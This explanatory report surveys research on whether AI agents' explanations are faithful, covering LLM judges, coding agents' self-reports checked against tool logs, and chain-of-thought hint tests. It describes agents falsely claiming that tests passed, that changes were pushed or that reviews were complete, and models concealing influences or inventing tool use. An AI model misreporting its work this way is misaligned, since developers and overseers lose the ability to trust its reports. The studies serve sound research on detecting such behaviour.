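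The 32 traces come from only 12 questions, so they are not 32 independent results. Vineis and colleagues allowed for this in their statistical test by keeping or reversing the sign of all of a question's differences together, which gives 4,096 possible combinations. Only about four of these produced an average difference in overall quality as large as the real one. The raters' preference on these questions is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but 12 questions can't show how the program would do on other kinds of work.

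Factors other than accuracy may also explain some of the preference. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) found that people and language models both tend to rate longer explanations higher, and this experiment did not control for the length of the narratives. The human references for faithfulness used the program's categories, which may have favoured narratives built from those categories.

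### How strong was the competition?

The pipeline always produced a narrative, whereas the direct method failed on 99 of the 548 traces (18.1%) after up to 20 attempts each. The researchers explain that a trace and its prompt could exceed 250,000 tokens, the limit of the free Gemini plan they used. The model itself accepts up to a million tokens, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026), so the direct method might have failed far less often on a paid plan. The token limit may not explain every failure, since the direct method also failed on 24% of the TRAIL traces, which were shorter than those of the other two agents.

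The failures may also have inflated the direct method's ratings, because people could rate only the narratives it produced. It produced narratives for 26 of the 32 traces checked by hand.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also ran the ReAct and plan-and-act agents, filled in the reports and wrote every narrative. Using one model makes the comparison fair, but this model is small, and small models probably benefit most from having a long task cut into short ones. A more capable model might write much better direct narratives, and we can't tell from this experiment how much of the pipeline's advantage would remain. The pipeline also calls the model at every step of the trace, while a direct narrative takes a single successful call. A stronger baseline would use those extra calls to check its draft against the trace and revise it, as He and Martens' agents do with loan narratives.

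This method suits question answering well because a question largely determines what a complete answer must contain. Requirements are harder to list for a request like "tidy up my project folder". If the agent deleted a file that the user needed, the report would list the deletion among the agent's actions, but no requirement would cover it. Similarly, if the agent had added to its answer that the bridge cost £2 million, neither R1 nor R2 would cover the price. A claim-to-evidence graph would include the price because it starts from the statements in the agent's message instead of the user's question.

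### When a language model grades the narratives

The judge rated the overall quality of 19 of 23 direct narratives (83%) positively, while people did so for only 22%. (For all 26 direct narratives that people rated, the figure was 31%.) People had rejected 15 of the 19 narratives the judge approved, so a company that used this judge to decide which explanations to send out would have sent mostly bad ones.

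The judge's ratings also greatly understate how useful the pipeline was. People's positive ratings were 75 percentage points higher for the full pipeline than for direct narratives, while the judge's were only 8 points higher. The judge also got the order of the two weaker methods wrong, preferring direct narratives to those from model-written reports. This is worse than the literature would suggest. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, reports that language models usually agree well with people when ranking story-writing systems against each other and less well when rating individual stories.

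Vineis and colleagues suggest that the judge may give different weight to fluency, apparent completeness and evidence from the trace. The table points to apparent completeness. The judge rated all 23 direct narratives as covering the essentials, including seven that people found incomplete. Fluency can't explain this, because the judge rated the writing in these narratives slightly lower than people did.

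A larger sample doesn't fix this. The team had the judge rate how well the pipeline and direct narratives covered the essentials in about 417 pairs. Both narratives got the same rating in 395 pairs, and the average difference was 0.07 of a rating category, compared with 0.85 when people rated the smaller set. The judge's difference is statistically significant, but it is mainly a precise estimate of how the judge rates the narratives.

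The judge did better at the narrower task of checking each narrative against the pipeline's report. It flagged 14 of the 16 narratives that people considered unfaithful to the trace. It also flagged 20 of the 70 that people accepted, and 12 of those 20 were based on model-written reports. Some of these flags may be valid, but the check favors narratives written from the pipeline's report, because the judge compares them with that same report. If the report wrongly labels a claim as supported, the narrator will repeat the mistake and the judge will approve it.

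Tests of a judge need to count false alarms as well as the faults it catches. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) took correct runs of a scripted customer-support agent and inserted faults, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often because the text it read was identical. When the same model received the full trace and instructions to check each step, it caught every fault of these four types and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. But it still rarely checked the reply. Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to some replies, and the judge flagged one of these promises every time but the other three only once in 42 cases.

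The question judges are asked about an explanation matters as much as the material they are given. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied explanations of why a set of rules denied someone's request. One family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough for a refusal. An explanation that mentioned only the assets was true but useless, because the family would reduce its assets, apply again and be refused again. Three judges gave 84 to 89% of such explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for the correctness of their reasons. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these ratings scored only 0.56 to 0.62 at separating explanations that could help from those that couldn't. When Arunkumar instead asked whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved, two judges scored 0.97 and 0.92,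 but the third scored 0.67. Arunkumar needed an exact calculation from the rules to find out which judges were good enough.

Other studies also find that judges do better on specific questions. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), judges agreed well with people about whether explanations of software failures gave the cause and suggested a fix, but they passed about 90% of the explanations for brevity, while people passed 58%. *XAI-Arena* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable overall result, a correlation of 0.69 between ratings by GPT-5.4 and by 48 people. This was calculated from 32 pairs of average ratings, one for each of four explanations on each of eight criteria. Much of the correlation may therefore reflect agreement that, for example, explanations of this kind are clearer than they are useful for taking action, which doesn't help anyone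 choose the best of the four. On usefulness for action alone, the judge ranked the four almost in the opposite order to people, though four explanations are too few to prove much. *XAI-Arena* recommends using such judges for screening, alongside human raters.

The structured report could supply the specific questions that judges handle better. For the bridge run, a program could generate the question "Does the narrative tell the user that no source gave the opening year?" instead of a general one about whether the narrative is good. It could generate one such question for each mismatch in a report. Someone would still have to read some of the traces, because the program would generate no question for a mismatch missing from the report.

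## What coding agents say they did, checked against their logs

Vineis and colleagues' program explains a run from the outside. Developers who use coding agents, which edit files and run commands in a software project, usually read the agent's own account, a closing message such as "I fixed the bug and all the tests pass." Like the nine-word message about the train, this is a self-report, and the agent selects what goes into it.

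Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' self-reports with what the agents had done. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with agents on their own projects, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Code. A session can leave three records: the plan the agent stated beforehand, the log of its tool calls (355,942 across all sessions) and its self-report. Since the agent doesn't write the log, researchers can check the other two against it.

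### Four measures on one short session

In this invented session, a developer has asked an agent to correct the dates on a shop's invoices:

```
plan      I'll read the date code, fix it and run the tests.

log   1   READ    invoice.py
      2   READ    dates.py
      3   WRITE   dates.py
      4   READ    dates.py
      5   WRITE   invoice.py
      6   READ    test_dates.py
      7   READ    test_invoice.py
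      8   WRITE   changelog.md

report    I fixed the date function in dates.py, and all tests pass.
```

The agent read two test files but never ran them.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compare the plan and the report with the tool calls by turning all three into sequences of action types, such as READ, WRITE and EXECUTE (running commands, tests or builds). A language model splits the plan and the report into statements, and cue words in each statement determine its type. The plan becomes READ, WRITE, EXECUTE, and the report becomes WRITE, EXECUTE, where the second claim counts as EXECUTE because it mentions tests.

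*Omission* is the share of logged actions that no claim refers to. Only the claim about `dates.py` matches an action here:

```
omission = 1 − actions matched by a claim ÷ actions in the log
         = 1 − 1/8 = 0.875
```

*Recoverability* measures how much of the log someone could reconstruct from the report alone. A language model sees only the report and lists the types of action it implies. Suppose it lists one WRITE and one EXECUTE. The log has three WRITEs and no EXECUTE, so one listed action matches:

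```
recoverability = 2 × matching actions ÷ (listed actions + logged actions)
               = 2 × 1 ÷ (2 + 8) = 0.20
```

*Divergence* is the share of the plan that the agent did not carry out in the planned order. LCS, the longest common subsequence, is the longest series of steps that occurs in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed. The plan and the log share READ, WRITE:

```
divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ length of plan
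           = 1 − 2/3 = 0.33
```

*Repair* is positive when the report resembles the plan more than the log:

```
repair = LCS(report, plan) ÷ length of report − LCS(report, log) ÷ length of report
       = 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5
```

It is positive here because the test run appears in the plan and the report but not in the log.

Across the real sessions, the results were as follows. The number of sessions varies because many agents never stated a plan.

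| Measure | Sessions | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 5,115 | 0.906 | 0.949 |
| Recoverability | 5,289 | 0.202 | 0.143 |
| Divergence | 2,646 | 0.357 | 0.333 |
| Repair | 2,327 | 0.105 | 0 |

### Why the omission figure is so high

On average, a self-report referred to about one action in eleven. The formula makes a low figure almost unavoidable, because each claim can match at most one action, and the median report contains four claims while the median session contains 59 actions. A report with those numbers would leave at least 1 − 4/59, or 0.93, of the actions unmatched, even if every claim were true and referred to a different action. The median unmatched share, 0.949, is what three matches out of 59 would give.

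Recoverability has a similar limit. If the model lists one correct action for each of four claims, it scores 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59), or 0.13.

The matching rules also make reports look less complete than they are. If an agent writes "I updated the date format in all 12 templates", it has reported twelve edits, but the rules count only one. The rules also match a claim that names a file to the first log entry with that name. In the invoice session, a claim about `dates.py` matches line 2, where the agent only read the file, and a second claim about it would match line 2 again.

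The headline figure shows that reports are very short compared with logs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that some shortening is inevitable, and say that its extent and what it leaves out are what matter. But their measure gives an unmentioned file read the same weight as an unmentioned deletion, so it can't show whether reports leave out anything a developer needs. They also found 1,148 actions that looked irreversible, such as commands that delete a whole folder. The share of those actions that the reports mentioned would have been more useful.

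In the paper's analysis, omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001). In a session of 59 actions, that is about one more unmentioned action, which is too little to help anyone decide which sessions to check. According to the paper's abstract, however, neither omission nor recoverability depended on whether a session later needed human correction.

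### Do reports drift toward the plan?

Agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average. An abandoned step is not necessarily a problem, since the agent may have learned from the code that the step was unnecessary. Divergence from the plan also did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's work.

Repair was positive in only 38.7% of sessions, so most reports did not resemble the plan more than the log. But repair tended to rise with divergence (the Spearman correlation was 0.548, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the sessions in the same order). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when an agent abandons its plan, its report drifts back toward the plan.

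Part of this correlation follows from the formulas. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the log contains every planned step. Anything the report shares with the plan it then also shares with the log, so repair can't be above zero. Each planned step missing from the log raises the limit:

```
repair ≤ divergence × length of plan ÷ length of report
```

For the invoice session, the limit is 0.33 × 3/2, or 0.5, which is exactly its score. Repair could therefore rise with divergence even if agents wrote their reports without regard to their plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich adjusted for the lengths of the three records, and the result hardly changed. But that adjustment can't remove a link built into the definitions. Swapping reports between sessions and recalculating the correlation would show how much of it comes from the definitions alone.

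Cue words determine the action types in the plan and the report, while tool names determine those in the log. This calls for further caution, because a word that misleads the classifier in both the plan and the report makes the two look alike.

### Claims that nothing in the log supports

Individual claims are easier to interpret than these averages. In one session, an agent reported "All tests pass" without running any tests. Its log contains twelve actions, and the only commands among them were text searches through the test files. Another agent reported "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local", meaning that it had sent its work to the project's shared copy. It had made three edits and checked the status of its changes, but never ran the command that sends them.

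Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count such claims. They classified about half with simple rules and the rest with a language model, then checked 99 of the model's classifications by hand. The model agreed with the human coder on 56%, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It accepted 37 claims that the coder rejected and rejected only seven that the coder accepted. Overall, 35.3% of claims were classified as unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich published the failed check and drew no conclusions from this figure, which they regard as a lower bound because the model accepted too many claims.

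*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a more reliable count. One researcher compared 435 reports from the same collection with the work records, and another verified the judgements. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37%. The similarity to 35.3% is a coincidence, since that is a share of claims and this is a share of reports. Yang and colleagues caution that their sample doesn't give a rate for the whole collection.

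They also classified 339 claims that an agent had admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often when the agent had made real edits and tests had passed. Much smaller groups misreported a number or a test result, attributed work to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation. Resolving one of these problems took a median of three more user messages.

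Studies based on user complaints miss any false report that the user believed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions, including most of SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. About 23% of these episodes involved an inaccurate self-report. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, although the overall number of problems per user message fell. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts failures reported by users, and 10.3% of them involved a false account of the agent's actions.

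### Short jobs and long ones

Controlled tests avoid this problem because the researchers know what the agent should have done. False reports seem to be uncommon on small jobs. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave agents a small project and a one-line instruction. It counted runs in which an agent claimed that tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and said almost nothing. Most of the agents never did any of these things, but Gemini CLI did one of them in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two.

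Long, tedious jobs gave much worse results. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models to review collections of 100 to 519 files, for example to find security faults in a billing service. They counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file reached the agent. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent still left at least one file unread. In 53% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27% it didn't mention the unread files. The combined rate of these misleading reports ranged from 59% of incomplete runs for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

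Smyth's team planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that read something from every file.

This test measures an omission readers would care about. The log alone would not reveal it, as with the train's missing confirmation lookup, but Smyth and colleagues could detect it because they had a list of the files.

They also tested whether it helps to make an agent split the work among subagents, which are further copies of the agent. For six of the models, this reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report rose from 81% to 94%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents don't improve honesty. The results are still better for someone who receives a report, because misleading reports fell from about 46% of all runs to about 30%.

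These percentages should not be applied to everyday work. The team made the reviews demanding, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour.

*AgentSWE* (2026) tests coding agents on building or improving other agents. Nine of the coding agents' final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. These numbers are small, but a developer with little time should probably check claims of success first.

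### Connecting claims to evidence

One remedy is to give every claim an evidence pointer. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a program that runs alongside a coding agent and builds a graph, a network of items joined by labelled links, so that a reviewer can start from a claim and follow the links back to the evidence. The program works in four steps:

1. Ordinary code copies the session transcript and divides it into *Trace Records*, such as messages, tool calls and their results. It doesn't interpret them.
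2. A language model groups closely related records into *Evidence Nodes*. A command and its output form one node, and files, plots and tables get nodes of their own.
3. The model groups these nodes into *Workflow Nodes*, each a phase of the work: context, plan, inspect, execute, validate or claim.
4. The model adds links of six types: *frames*, *uses*, *produces*, *informs*, *checked_by* and *supports*.

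In the invoice session, the edit on line 3 has a *produces* link to the edited file, which should have a *supports* link to the claim about `dates.py`. No test ran, so the file should have no *checked_by* link, and the claim "all tests pass" should have no support.

But a model draws these links, and it could cite lines 6 and 7, where the agent read the test files, as support for "all tests pass". The survey by Wang and colleagues distinguishes evidence that *supports* a conclusion from events that merely *influence* it. Reading the tests may well have made the agent confident that they would pass, but it doesn't show that they did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's adjudicator had to make a similar judgement about each claim, and it was often too lenient.

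Kim and colleagues evaluated LEDGER on two sessions, which they reviewed themselves. In the first, an agent analysed air-quality data. Its first script failed because an optional software package was missing, and the graph linked this failure to the repair, the successful rerun and the final report. In the second, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a code library for working with networks. Its first version passed the tests. The agent then looked up how similar functions handle missing nodes, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. Its final message mentioned only one passing run, but the graph showed which behaviour each run had tested.

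These examples show what the graph can contain, but Kim and colleagues did not measure how many of its links were correct or whether other people found errors faster with it than with the plain log. They acknowledge that the links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so the interface keeps the original records available.

Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that a capable model can judge fairly well whether a log supports a claim if it is given the types of error to look for. Their detector, built on GPT-6 Astra and guided by their classification of errors, caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The comparison somewhat favours the detector because the other prompt was so brief, and the team warns that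 its own annotations may share errors with the detector.

### Claims about actions and claims about outcomes

Of the 20,641 claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted, 63% were about actions, 32% about outcomes and 5% about things the agent had not done. Each kind needs a different pointer:

| Claim | Kind | Where the pointer should lead |
|---|---|---|
| "I edited dates.py" | Action | The edit |
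| "All tests pass" | Outcome | A test run after the last edit, with its result |
| "I didn't touch the payment code" | Non-action | A search of the whole log for changes to payment files |

An outcome claim, such as "the date bug is fixed", needs a pointer to the action that verified the outcome. A pointer to the edit on line 3 would show only that the agent had tried to fix the bug. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that review software could mark outcome claims that have no verifying action in the log. In the invoice session, the software would put a warning next to "all tests pass".

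Even when the agent did run a check, it may have been the wrong one. Yang and colleagues describe three such cases:

- An agent reported that a live service was "deployed and healthy" after sending a fix. The health check was real, but it applied to the previous version, and the new one had not started.
- An agent filtered the output of a code checker down to a line saying that it had checked 236 files, then reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error, and showed that the same line can appear alongside error messages.
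- An agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it had to work with and assured the user that it would start normally. It hung on the user's next attempt.

A useful pointer therefore has to identify the version and the conditions of the check and lead to its full output. Yang's team would have the agent report that the plugin passed its test with the stand-in but that its startup in the real program has not been checked.

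A passing test run on the right version can still be weak evidence that the work is correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents add features to software in stages, and hidden tests check each stage. When an agent's own last test passed, the stage passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. If the previous stage had failed, the rate fell to 24.5%. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 184 failed submissions in which the last test run had passed and the agent had claimed success. In 93 of them, that run was the project's own test suite, so the agent's choice of tests was not always the problem.

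If the invoice agent had run both test files and both had passed, a pointer to that run would fully support the claim "all tests pass". The bug might still be there, because the invoices could show the wrong date in a case that neither file tests.

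## Whether a model's stated reasons match its internal computation

A log can show that a coding agent never ran the tests it reported, but not whether the reasons it gave for its choices were the real ones. To check the reasons, researchers have to examine the model's internal activations, or change the input and see whether the answer changes.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When they asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the method children learn at school. Inside the model, they found two other calculations running side by side:

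| Internal path 1: rough size | Internal path 2: last digit | The model's own account |
|---|---|---|
| One number is near 36 and the other near 60 | One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | Add the ones: 6 + 9 = 15 |
| Add something near 36 to something near 60 | Look up 6 + 9 | Carry the 1 |
| The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 | Add the tens: 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, giving 95 |

The two paths together give the right answer, 95, because it is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Neither path carries a 1. The researchers found the same features whether they gave the model a bare sum or asked the question in a conversation.

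The step that looks up 6 + 9 also appeared in unexpected places. In a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model used it to predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this step with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which is good evidence that the model uses the step to predict the year.

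According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do arithmetic through a separate process. The model also gave its explanation after answering. If it had first written out the ones, the carried 1 and the tens, its answer could have depended on those steps. The example is therefore stronger evidence about after-the-fact explanations than about chains of thought.

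### Explanations learned from Frogger players

Some years earlier, Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and colleagues had deliberately built a program that learned to explain actions by imitating people. They used *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog must cross a road and a river. *Rationalization* (2017) describes their aim as explaining an agent's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior". They treated this as translation from the game state and the frog's move into an English sentence.

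The team needed examples to train a translation program, so they had people think aloud while they played. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), a retrospective on the project, reports that 12 players supplied 225 pairs of moves and explanations in the first phase. For *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), 60 players supplied more than 2,000. Speech recognition software transcribed their comments, and the players then reviewed their moves and corrected the text. A neural network trained on these pairs could write similar explanations for new situations.

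In a user study, people watched videos of the frog making a move. Each video came with three explanations: one from the network, one chosen at random from the players' comments, and one that three researchers agreed was best. Participants rated whether each explanation looked human, justified the move and helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did.

Users liked the generated explanations, but the network had learned only from the players' comments and had no access to any agent's decision process. This study had no such process to describe, because human players made the moves in the videos. The ratings measured plausibility, so if the network wrote that the frog moved left to avoid a truck, and the video showed a truck, the explanation could get top ratings on every question.

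### From an attribution graph to a written account

Lindsey's team found the two addition paths in an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the internal steps behind one output. Turning such a graph into sentences takes six steps. In a simpler example, the model has to finish a sentence by naming the capital of the state that Dallas is in, and it answers "Austin".

1. *Find features.* Single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a *replacement model*, which imitates part of the original using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. They label a feature by reading passages that activate it.
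2. *Trace influence.* For this prompt, a program calculates how strongly each active feature raised or lowered other features and the output.
3. *Prune.* The program removes features and links that contributed little.
4. *Group and name.* The researchers combine related features by hand into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital".
5. *Write the story.* The model first works out that Dallas is in Texas, then that the capital of Texas is Austin.
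6. *Test it by intervention.* The researchers suppress or replace groups of features in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" made it name other state capitals, and replacing "Texas" with "California" made it answer "Sacramento".

The last step is necessary because the graph describes the replacement model, which doesn't reproduce the original exactly. The tests support the two-step explanation, but it is incomplete because the graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", which a one-sentence summary would probably leave out.

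The researchers use their own judgement to label the features, group them and decide which paths to write about. The labels are approximate. One of the "Texas" features, for example, responds to text about the state's law and government. The researchers chose the labels and groups before they measured the effects of the interventions, so they could not adjust either to fit the results. They note that the method guarantees that some effects of an intervention will match the graph, so they give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

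The researchers estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even in those, it captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

A language model can do the grouping and naming. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives a model the 50 most influential features for a prompt and asks it to sort them into meaningful groups. Its instructions forbid groups for sentence structure or prompt format. This rule makes graphs easier to read, but it could hide the real explanation. If the train-booking agent simply picks the last train in the list, the features for list position explain its choice, but the annotating model might leave them ungrouped.

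Lindsey and colleagues also used graphs to check written reasoning. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it really did compute the square root of 64. They then asked it to multiply the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate directly, by 5. In one version, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph suggested that it had guessed, but could have missed a calculation. In another version, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. According to the graph, it had got the 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5.

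That reasoning presents the steps in the usual order, and nothing in it suggests that the model started from the answer. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the reasoning changed to reach the new one. In the square root problem, the model kept getting the right answer whatever the user suggested.

### What hint experiments measure

Changing a suggested answer doesn't require access to a model's activations, so researchers can do it on thousands of questions. The best-known experiment of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same design to test 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run:

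1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. If the model switches to that answer, count the hint as an influence.
4. Check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

```
faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint
                    ÷ all influenced answers
                  = 7,161 ÷ 10,276
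                  = 69.7%
```

Young reports that in Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In his own study of models dating up to early 2026, rates ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size had little to do with the rate.

These figures don't establish that models have become much more open about hints, because Young also retested DeepSeek-R1 and got 75%, nearly twice the earlier figure. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his criterion for an acknowledgement was broader, and that the model itself may have changed.

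How a study decides what counts as an acknowledgement makes a large difference to its results. Young's main method had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer. His second method counted any response with a telltale phrase as an acknowledgement and sent only the rest to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, main method | Acknowledged, phrase search first |
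|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% | 69% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 54% | 97% |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79% | 88% |

For the professor hint, the gap is 43 percentage points. A response might mention the professor, present the solution as independent, and then give the professor's answer. A phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement, even though the response misleads the reader about what determined the answer. The choice of method also changes how models rank: Qwen3.5-27B came first with the phrase search and seventh with the main method.

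A model can switch to the hinted option by chance, especially when there are only four options. *CRoS* (2026) therefore uses open-ended questions and counts only cases where the model was right without the hint. Most of these tests use misleading hints, but suggestions in everyday prompts are often correct. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 95% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, so tests with misleading hints may overstate how often models acknowledge hints in everyday use.

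Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these experiments confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model does many things at once when it computes an answer, and any readable text has to leave some of them out. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the reasoning texts that failed a hint test counted as faithful by other measures. They also found that a hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it, so incomplete reasoning can still be part of what causes the answer.

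This is a fair objection to calling every omission a false explanation, because mentioning every small influence would be useless. But the hint tests concern influences that changed the answer. If the professor's opinion changed the model's answer from B to C, reasoning that leaves it out doesn't explain why the model chose C.

Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in ordinary use instead. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, then yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, giving different reasoning each time. Both explanations may look sensible, but something other than the rivers' lengths must have influenced at least one answer. Models trained to reason at length did better on such tests but still produced some unfaithful reasoning.

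### Summaries shown in place of the reasoning

Young could read his models' full reasoning, but users of closed models often can't, because several providers show them only a summary of the chain of thought, written by a language model. The summary saves users time and prevents competitors from training on the original, but summarizing is another step at which information can get lost.

Suppose the original reasoning mentions a hint in 70% of the cases where the hint changed the answer, and the summary keeps 80% of those mentions. Users would see the hint mentioned in 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, of cases. In the other 44%, they couldn't tell whether the original reasoning had failed to mention the hint or the summary had left it out. Outside researchers could run a hint test on the summaries, but they would measure only the combined rate of 56%. To measure how faithful the summaries are to the reasoning,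 they would need the original text from the provider.

Young's percentages are for full reasoning texts, so they don't show how faithful such summaries are. Using a keyword search, he also found that on average about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the models' final answers. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers.

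Young suggests that the models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that the models were asked to answer a multiple-choice question, not to list what influenced them, so a short answer would leave the hint out. Either way, someone who saw only the answers would usually not have learned about the hint.

### Putting activations into words

If neither the reasoning nor its summary is reliable, another option is to generate text from the activations themselves. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the language model under study to do this. One, the *verbalizer*, receives an activation, which is a long list of numbers from one point in the text, and writes a description of it. The other, the *reconstructor*, receives only the description and tries to recover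 the numbers. Training adjusts both copies to make the recovered numbers closer to the original:

```
score = 1 − reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation
```

The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the copies had practised on summaries of the preceding text, and rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 with full training. But a description can score well without being true, or even being in ordinary language, since the two copies could develop a private code. In tests for such a code, paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly, so the information seems to be in the meaning of the words.

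The researchers also tested whether the descriptions captured something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet about someone grabbing a carrot. At the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description, then used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations. They added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. This worked about half the time, typically producing a second line that ended in "mouse" or "house".

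One of their case studies involves the kind of false report that coding agents make. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the question, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

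The second method was needed because the descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, a description might refer to a king or a chronicle that the text never mentions. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and statements that appeared at several neighbouring points in the text were more likely to be true.

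Researchers can't use the text to check a statement that the model suspects it is being tested, as they can with a statement about a Korean king. Fraser-Taliente's team checked such statements indirectly, by comparing how often the descriptions mentioned testing in different settings. The descriptions did so more often in safety tests than in real use, and less often after the team made the tests more realistic. This is reasonable evidence of a trend across many conversations, but any one description could still be wrong.

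*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) make the more basic criticism that a description can identify an activation without describing it correctly. A text that names the wrong Korean king would still distinguish an activation about Korean history from others about cooking or football. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that his descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. He took this mostly as confirmation that the training had worked, "not that the descriptions are good". Simple classifiers trained directly on the activations sorted them into categories more accurately.

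An *activation oracle* answers a specific question about a model's activations instead of writing a general description of them. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the oracle is a language model whose prompt contains another model's activations and a plain-English question about them. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) warns that fine-tuned oracles can fail to detect particular concepts, so a "no" from an oracle doesn't prove that a concept is absent from the activation.

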